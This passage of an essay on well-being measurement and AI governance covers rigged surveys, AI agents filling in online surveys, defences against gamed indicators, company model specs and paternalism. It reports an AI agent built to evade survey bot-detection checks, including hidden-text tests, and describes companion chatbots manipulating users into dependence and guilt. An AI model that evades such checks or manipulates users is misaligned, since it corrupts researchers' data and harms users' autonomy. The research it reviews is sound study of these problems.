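Their argument rests mostly on incentives and on what governments have done to other statistics, but Chinese local officials have used some of the methods they describe. Citing a Nanjing newspaper, a blogger described a telephone survey of prosperity in one town, in a post that China Digital Times republished. Residents received a booklet of model answers, in which the correct level of happiness was "Between 90 and 100", and village officials promised 2,000 yuan to anyone who gave them. On the day of the survey, many telephones stopped working, mostly those of people who were poor or had quarrelled with officials.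 The Chinese newspaper article *花式“讨好评”，难获“真满意”* (2023) recounts another case, in which residents could earn 100 to 300 yuan by recording themselves telling a surveyor that they were satisfied. Six officials faced discipline. These cases show that officials will rig a satisfaction survey when their careers depend on it, but not how often.

### Surveys that AI answers

AI systems can also distort measures of well-being by filling in the surveys. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that completed surveys by itself and evaded the usual checks. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a person. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, objected that passing one survey's checks is much easier than maintaining a believable user account on a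 platform that looks for suspicious patterns. One of these researchers works for Prolific, a large survey platform, and another used to advise it.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (October 2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 tests for detecting AI agents, both on agents and on 211 people whom they watched take the survey in person. They kept the five that worked best, including one for unnatural typing and others with instructions in transparent text, which only a program would read. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of the five. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific, not significantly different from the in-person rate, to 41% on a service using Amazon's MTurk. People on MTurk seemed much more tolerant of using AI to complete surveys than the people tested in person, but the difference was no longer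 significant after excluding responses that failed a test.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 surveys and other tasks the workers had submitted, to find who had used the chatbot for help. Workers had used ChatGPT for only 1% of the submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. But in 55% of the assisted submissions, ChatGPT had supplied an opinion, preference or other personal answer, the kind of answer well-being surveys need. The researchers running the studies paid for almost all of the assisted work.

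If AI wrote 1% of survey answers, and its answers averaged 8 while people's own averaged 7, the national average would be 7.01, barely higher than without AI. Comparing heavy and light users of AI is riskier, because Sehgal and colleagues found that people who used ChatGPT more were more likely to have it help with a submission. Suppose heavy users' true average is 6, but AI writes 5% of their answers and always gives an 8. Their measured average will be 6.1, which is enough to hide a loss of 0.1. Trials that take AI away from one group could have a similar problem, since only the control group could still use AI to answer.

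Most people who let AI answer surveys for them probably just want the payment, which currently limits the problem. Zhang and colleagues commissioned one agent whose designer knew all the tests. None of the tests it attempted caught it, but the agent cost $6.23 per survey and earned $1. A company or government that wanted a particular result might consider $6,230 for a thousand answers cheap.

### Defences and their costs

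An independent body can collect the data. Frey and Stutzer suggested an agency as independent as a central bank, though they noted in 2011 that nobody had tested how well such rules would work. China's GDP figures have since provided a test. In 2009, the national statistics bureau began checking local figures with survey teams it had already placed in 40% of counties. The bureau appointed and paid the teams, so county leaders had less power over them. Nian (2023), in *Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation*, compared counties with and without teams, using the growth of night-time light in satellite images to judge how far officials had exaggerated economic growth. The exaggeration fell by 0.58 percentage points, or about 5% of reported growth, in counties with a team.

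The teams had less effect in places with weak institutions and on leaders with the most to gain from promotion. In counties with teams, official plans then emphasized attracting business more, but not social welfare. Checking the figures seems to have made officials work harder on the target, but not care more about what it left out.

An audit also has to catch enough of the inflation to change behaviour. In the ten-unit example, suppose auditors find and remove a share q of the inflation. A unit spent on inflating the score then brings 0.3 × (1 − q), which is less than the 0.1 from honest effort only if q is above two-thirds. If auditors also deduct a penalty equal to the inflation they find, q only has to be above a third.

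Another defence is to hide some indicators from the optimiser. The agents failed Zhang and colleagues' tests every time when their designers did not know the tests. But Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, point out that science depends on shared methods, and that people learn what to evade from every published test. The public also could not debate what the government measures if the indicators were secret. A statistics office could instead publish a large pool of questions and draw a few at random each year. Companies could keep a well-being survey out of a chatbot's training data, but if managers then used that survey to choose between versions of the chatbot, the survey would become a target too.

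Analysts can check reports of happiness against behaviour and health. Frey and Stutzer note that happier people sleep better and are less likely to die by suicide, and that their friends and spouses also rate them as happier. If an app's users report more happiness but sleep no better and seem no happier to their friends, there is reason to doubt the reports. But suicide is too rare to be a useful measure in most trials, and tracking sleep or faces is intrusive. Brain scans still depend on self-reports, because researchers calibrated them against what people said about their happiness.

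Checking that respondents are human is intrusive too. Tchernichovski and Jacoby expect survey companies to turn to video, eye tracking and other biometric checks, which could drive away undocumented workers and political minorities. A survey could then lose the people whose lives are going worst. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, examined less intrusive methods and found that removing bogus respondents generally improved the data, but that no single method was reliable.

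Taking a product away from a random group of users, as the trials of Facebook and ChatGPT did, shows whether a high score depends on the product. If users are dependent on the product, it matters when the score is measured.

| | Mood out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Before he tried the product | 7 |
| After a year of using it | 7 |
| Two weeks after giving it up | 5 |
| Three months after giving it up | 7 |

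A two-week trial would show a benefit of 2 points, even though the product had only made him miserable without it. Measuring again after three months would correct the mistake. But longer trials cost more and lose more participants, and the company may have replaced the product by the time the results arrive. It could also be wrong to withdraw something a person relies on, such as an assistant that reads to a blind user. A longer trial also doesn't help if the product has permanently changed what people expect from life.

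Frey and Gallus also propose publishing many indicators, because a government would find it hard to manipulate them all. This works only if the government commits in advance to the indicators it will be judged by. Otherwise, a long list makes it easier for the government to find one that has gone up.

### Who can inflate which standard

Tests of what people can do are the hardest measures for a company to inflate. A chatbot can persuade a student that she is making progress, but that belief won't get her through a supervised exam. Similarly, an auditor who uses an appeal button to try to reach an official will find out if the button is fake. Governments can inflate test results more easily, because they may set the exam and choose who sits it. These tests also cover only the abilities that somebody thought to check. Most existing measures of capability are questionnaires or counts, which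 are much easier to inflate.

Measures of feelings are most easily inflated by the company whose product people are using when they are asked how they feel. A single company would struggle to raise the results of a national life satisfaction survey run by an independent office, unless millions of people learn from its product how others live. A government that controls the office could raise them by excluding some people from the survey. How easily an objective list measure can be inflated depends on the good being measured. Credentials are much easier to fake than a long life, because a university can award them to students who lack the knowledge they are meant to certify.

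Preferences are harder to fake than any self-report, since people have to spend money to make a purchase but not to give a false answer about their happiness. But preferences are easier to change, and companies already profit from changing them. Suppose a unit of effort can add £1 to what customers would pay by improving a product, or £3 by making it habit-forming. A company with ten units of effort will make the product habit-forming and add £30 to what customers would pay, even if no regulator has set a target. An economist who relied only on preferences would record the £30 as a benefit and have nothing to check it against. Someone using a well-being score could still ask the customers' friends, test what the customers can do, or survey them again after they had stopped using the product.

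## When AI governance may override people's choices

An official who learned that people felt better after giving up an AI product could publish the finding and leave people to act on it, or she could stop the company from selling the product. Evidence that a product makes people worse off is a reason to act, but it doesn't settle how far anyone may interfere with customers who want to keep using the product.

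### From statistics to bans

Publishing statistics interferes least with people's choices, because anyone can ignore them. For example, the published ImpactBench results show that AI models did badly at supporting learning. A parent can decide whether to use those results when choosing a product.

Impact assessments make the company responsible for examining how its product affects people. In 2020 the IEEE, an international association of engineers, issued a standard for assessing how AI systems affect human well-being. Schiff and Ayesh (2020), in *IEEE 7010*, describe it as one of the first international standards on the social and ethical effects of AI, and as guidance for people who design, deploy or buy such systems. Assessors identify whom a system affects, choose indicators, collect data, use the results to improve the system, and repeat the process over its lifetime. The indicators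 cover areas such as feelings, life satisfaction, community and work, so the result is a dashboard for a single product. IEEE 7010 is only a recommended practice, so a company can decline to follow it. A company that does follow it can still release a product that makes people worse off.

Warnings reach people while they are using a product. OpenAI has ChatGPT remind users to take a break during long sessions. A California law passed in 2025 requires companion chatbot operators to give similar reminders at least every three hours to users they know are minors.

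Defaults go further, because they determine what happens to people who do nothing. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), most of the spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change. For example, a model should approach questions objectively unless a user asks it to argue for one side. A daily time limit that users could lift would also be a default.

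A design duty restricts what a company may build, and users can't waive it. OpenAI has imposed one on itself by barring its models from relationships that weaken users' ties to other people. Limits on a product restrict who may use it, how much, or for what. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), ChatGPT should refuse sexualised or violent immersive role play with users aged 13 to 17, under principles OpenAI added in December 2025.

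Bans interfere most with people's choices. In September 2026, New York City's public schools banned AI for the coming school year for students through the eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14 (ABC News, *NYC, the nation's largest school district, bans AI for students*, 2026). The moratorium covers generative AI tools that students use themselves. It affects nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of the city's enrolment, according to Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* Los Angeles announced its own moratorium the same week, and Education Week later described it as covering all students.

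Both districts had restricted AI before. According to Mills Rodrigo (2026) in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York blocked it a month later. By August 2023, New York's schools chancellor had embraced the technology and Los Angeles was considering a more permissive policy.

This order is approximate. A chatbot ban that applies only at school may interfere with a child less than a strict daily limit that applies everywhere, because she can still use the chatbot at home.

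### The rules AI companies write for their own models

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), its current framework for how its Claude models should behave. Under this framework, Claude should give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests, without being paternalistic. It should also not flatter people, or encourage them to rely on it when this isn't in their interest.

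Askell and colleagues accept reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who has said she wants to become a better programmer might not endorse having Claude write it for her. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

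OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the spec's new passage on paternalism. OpenAI thinks a model fails its user if it aims only for immediate approval, but that a model which privately decides what the user "really" wants is "risking paternalism or worse". For example, a user might want to send an angry email. The model can mention that he might regret it and help him think it over, but it should not treat its prediction of what he might decide as a decision he has already made.

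The two companies would probably want their models to handle the email the same way, because Anthropic also wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Their approaches to dependence differ more. To apply Anthropic's test, Claude has to predict what the user would conclude if she reflected, which she may never have done. Her conclusion also depends on when she reflects. A woman who would have rejected an AI companion at the start might sincerely endorse it after a year, once she has stopped caring about her friends.

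OpenAI's rule on companionship deals with this problem more directly. In an October version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) forbade any relationship that undermines the user's "capacity or desire" for meaningful human interaction. The rule had root-level authority, so neither users nor developers could override it. If a user feels like giving up on her friends, the model should sympathise and suggest telling them how she feels, rather than invite her to rely on the model instead.

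The word "desire" matters because a rule that protected only her capacity to see her friends would let a chatbot make her lose interest in them. By protecting the desire as well, OpenAI ruled out a manufactured preference for the chatbot, even if she had come to endorse it. Mowshowitz considers the 2026 Model Spec similar overall to the previous one, in both philosophy and practice.

Both companies admit that their models don't fully follow these rules. OpenAI has therefore added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its new models. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI defines this as an unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life, and that a model update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. These figures come from OpenAI's own evaluations and from clinicians who reviewed the responses. They are evidence that the model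 followed the rules more closely, but they don't measure whether its users saw more of their friends.

### Does a company need the same justification as a state?

There are good reasons to allow a company more freedom than a state to act on its own view of what is good for people. A government can apply a limit to everyone and punish those who break it, but a user who dislikes how a company's chatbot behaves can go to a competitor. Businesses also refuse to sell things they think are bad for their customers, and most people accept that a café may stop serving spirits.

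However, a government has to answer to voters and courts for its view. A critic writing in Lawfare finds the ethics Anthropic chose for its constitution typical of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, recommend basing the constitution's undefined ethical terms on human rights law. That would give outsiders a standard to hold Anthropic to, but it wouldn't specify how much time with a chatbot is too much.

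A company also has money at stake. It could present a rule as concern for users when the rule mainly protects it from lawsuits, or leave out a protection that would cost it revenue. Its best justification for its rules is therefore users' consent. If it publishes the rules, tells users when it applies them in a conversation and lets people leave easily, those who stay have some reason to accept them. This justification weakens when a few companies with similar rules serve most of the market. Users then can't avoid the rules by switching companies, so the rules work more like laws. The companies would owe people some of what a state owes them, including public reasons and a way to object.

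Some company rules aren't paternalistic because they end the company's own interference with users' choices rather than override those choices. An example is a rule that removes app messages meant to make users feel guilty for logging off.

Even a justified change can hurt people. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which some users grieved when an AI companion's personality changed. A company that encouraged users' attachment should at least give them notice, and perhaps let them keep the old version for a while.

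### The case for leaving adults alone

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. One of his reasons was that even the most ordinary person knows far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can, so the public will probably get things wrong when it interferes in their private life. Measures of well-being don't fully answer this objection, because an average loss of well-being doesn't show that a product harms a particular person.

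Mill allowed some interference. He accepted warning labels on poisons, since no buyer could want to be unaware of the danger. He would let an officer pull someone back from an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him. He also thought drink sellers' interest in promoting drunkenness was a real evil that justified restricting them. A company that profits from a manufactured preference is in a position similar to that of the drink sellers. It may know more than its user does about what will keep her talking, because it can compare her with millions of other people. Mill's confidence in people's self-knowledge is less well founded here than it was for Victorian drinkers.

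The philosopher Jonathan Quong objects to paternalism even if officials always know what is good for people. In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), he defines paternalism by its motive: trying to benefit a person because you think she would manage her own affairs badly, even with all the relevant information. This doesn't require force, so a subsidy or a chatbot's refusal could count. Quong considers paternalism wrong because it treats an adult as if she couldn't form, revise and pursue her own idea of a good life, though he allows that other considerations could outweigh this wrong.

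Telling a woman that her companion app is designed to prolong conversations isn't paternalistic on Quong's definition, because it gives her better information without questioning her judgement. Limiting her hours once she has understood this does imply that she can't run her own life. The limit is less insulting if she agrees with it, as some of the TikTok users who found the app addictive might. A ban on covert manipulation isn't insulting either, because highly competent people can fail to notice a hidden influence.

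Robert Sugden would stop measuring welfare for this purpose. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he judges markets by the opportunity they give people to get whatever they want and are willing to pay for, as long as the other people in the transaction agree. People's wants don't have to be consistent. Suppose a man subscribes to a companion app every Friday night and cancels every Monday morning. To measure his welfare, an economist would have to decide whether to trust his Friday preference or his Monday one. Sugden would be satisfied that the man could act on both.

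Sugden proved that competitive markets do well by this test even when people's preferences are inconsistent, a counterpart to the first welfare theorem that doesn't rely on fixed rankings. A market that sold someone bundle P under their old preferences and bundle Q under their new ones would pass, even if the seller of Q had caused the change. Sugden defends this by arguing that responsible people can treat all their choices as their own, including those they later reverse.

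This criterion would still count against an app that hid its price or was hard to cancel. It is less useful when people want things that no individual can buy. For example, a student can't buy a campus without TikTok, and a woman whose friends have all turned to chatbots can't buy back their company. The criterion also doesn't depend on how people's wants arise, so an app that gradually made someone want nothing else would pass as long as everything else stayed on sale.

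### When manipulation is uncertain

Supporters of regulation can argue that stopping manipulation restores people's choices instead of overriding them. This is convincing when there is proof of manipulation, such as a chatbot's instructions to make users feel guilty about leaving. Usually the evidence is less clear. A woman may prefer her AI companion to her friends because the app steered her towards it, or because she enjoys its company more.

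Suppose manipulation explains why a share p of an app's users are attached to it. If a measure would benefit each of them by g and cost each of the other users c, its total benefit exceeds its total cost when

p × g > (1 − p) × c

which is the same as p > c ÷ (g + c). The table uses invented effects, in points of life satisfaction for a year.

| Measure | Benefit to a manipulated user | Cost to any other user | Share needed |
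|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0.2 | 0.01 | 5% |
| Daily limit that users can lift | 0.5 | 0.1 | 17% |
| Daily limit that users can't lift | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Ban | 1 | 3 | 75% |

Officials who thought the app had manipulated 30% of its users could defend a warning or a limit that users could lift, but not a fixed limit or a ban. The calculation leaves out the insult to competent users. It also assumes that officials know how much the manipulated users would gain. That gain may depend on whether officials judge it by those users' old standards or their new ones.

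Officials could instead look for measures that make sense whether or not there was manipulation. For example, they could require the app to offer each user a month's break, save her conversations, and ask her afterwards whether she wanted to come back. A user who stayed only out of habit might not return, while one who valued the companion could return or refuse the break. But a break wouldn't help if the app had permanently changed what she wanted.

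People may also use the law to bind themselves. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill imagined factory workers who would all be better off working nine hours a day instead of ten for about the same pay. If nine hours were only a custom, each worker could gain by working a tenth hour, and the custom would collapse. The workers might need a law to get what they all wanted, and passing it wouldn't imply that any of them was incompetent. The students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok were in a similar position, whether or not TikTok had manipulated them.

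This reply doesn't justify the law to people who disagree with it. A campus ban on TikTok would override the choice of students who opposed it, for the sake of the other students. That isn't paternalism, but it still needs a justification. Manipulation can also affect the vote. If an app had made most people in a town indifferent to their friends, they would vote to keep it. When nobody knows whether this has happened, the town could go without the app for a few months before voting, though this has the same weakness as the individual break.

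Children are a much clearer exception. Mill applied his principle only to adults, and it isn't insulting to think that a ten-year-old can't yet plan her own life. Schools don't have to prove that AI manipulates pupils before restricting it, because they already decide how pupils spend their lessons, but they should still have evidence that a restriction helps.

That evidence is mixed, since the ordinary chatbot in Bastani's experiment set students back but the teacher-led tutor in Sierra Leone helped them. A ban on all generative AI for students removes the useful tools along with the harmful ones. New York's moratorium is therefore easier to defend as a one-year pause to find out which tools help than as a permanent policy. The argument about immaturity provides less support for Los Angeles's moratorium, because it covers students who are nearly adults.

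### Letting the people affected set the standard

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should meet standards negotiated by everyone with a stake in it, rather than simply satisfy preferences, partly because preferences fail to capture much of what people value. The standards should suit the system's social role, such as that of a general assistant. People already expect doctors and teachers to meet the standards of their roles, even when a patient or pupil would prefer otherwise.

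For a companion app, the negotiators could include current and former users, their friends and families, and the company. They might agree that a companion can be affectionate but must not belittle a user's friends. The company would have to follow the rule because the people affected had accepted it, and no official would need to decide how much friendship is good for a person.

A record of people's preferences leaves out the reasons behind them, while a loosely worded value such as "care" can mean almost anything. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), by Joe Edelman and colleagues, recommends representing what people value with "thick models of value", which have enough structure to distinguish lasting values from passing impulses and to account for how people's choices depend on their relationships and society.

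For example, a woman who opens her companion app every night seems to have a strong preference for it. If someone asked her what makes an evening good, she might say she likes having somebody notice when she is upset. She could then consider whether the app really notices, and whether a friend or a better-designed app might notice too.

AI products still influence negotiation, because users who have grown attached to them will defend them. The people an app has harmed most may be the least likely to take part, while its owner can afford to send experts. Including former users and users' friends would help, since their views are less likely to depend on attachment to the product.

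AI companies have not gone this far. OpenAI has used public comments to revise its Model Spec and has asked people where they disagree with the 2026 version, but it decides what to do with their answers.

### One companion, four standards

The woman with the AI companion is a useful test case. She is a competent adult and is content, and although she sees her friends less than she used to, nothing has gone wrong as judged by her present preferences.

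General evidence about AI companions doesn't settle her case. *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) describes short-term improvements in loneliness and mood, but also emotional dependence, worsening symptoms and self-harm. *Social Junk Food* (SmarterArticles, 2026) discusses a *Nature Human Behaviour* study that found that the people who confided most in AI companions had the lowest well-being, especially if they had few people to talk to, though unhappy people may confide more in the first place.

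The strongest measure that each standard could support depends on what someone could show.

| Standard | What someone would need to show | Strongest measure |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced utility | her days as a whole feel worse than they would without the companion | a duty to remove the features responsible |
| Life satisfaction | people like her rate their lives lower because of it, and not because their scales have shifted | a warning, and a daily limit that she can lift |
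| Capabilities | it has made her less able to see or make friends | a design duty that she can't waive, or a fixed limit if the loss is severe and she could not have foreseen it |
| Objective list | she has less friendship, and the companion does not provide it | public support for friendship, and reminders that she has agreed to |

Judging her welfare by her feelings would require a record of whole days. Suppose the companion makes each of three hours every evening 2 points better, a gain of 6. If it also made each of her other 13 waking hours half a point worse, the loss of 6.5 would outweigh the gain. Researchers would then have to look for the cause of the loss. If messages from the app were making her restless at work, a regulator could ban them without changing her evenings. If her other hours were no worse, this standard would give no grounds for interfering.

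Her life satisfaction rose from 6 to 8, so an analyst who trusts that rating has to count the companion as a success. A trial might show that it makes similar users less satisfied on average, but she might be an exception. A warning and an adjustable limit would give her the evidence and let her decide. An official who wanted to go further by judging her satisfaction by her old standard would need to show that the companion had talked her out of that standard. With that evidence, he could act against the company for manipulating her and wouldn't need to restrict her.

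An assessor of capabilities would ask whether a friend would come if she called, whether she could still get to know a stranger, and whether she could leave the app without losing years of conversations. If she had these options and preferred not to use them, she would be like Sen's fasting man, and there would be nothing to correct. If she was losing them, a rule like OpenAI's ban on undermining human relationships would be reasonable, because it would protect them without making her use them. A fixed limit would be much harder to justify, because officials would usually have months to explain the danger to her.

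A list that includes friendship requires the least evidence of harm, since weaker friendships are themselves a loss. Yet compulsion would also achieve the least here, because a ban on the companion would not give her any friends and might leave her grieving. A government could pay for clubs and other places to meet people, and the app could remind her to call someone if she had asked it to and had not changed her mind. Her friends can still reason with her and try to persuade her, as Mill thought anyone may do when an adult seems to be making a mistake.
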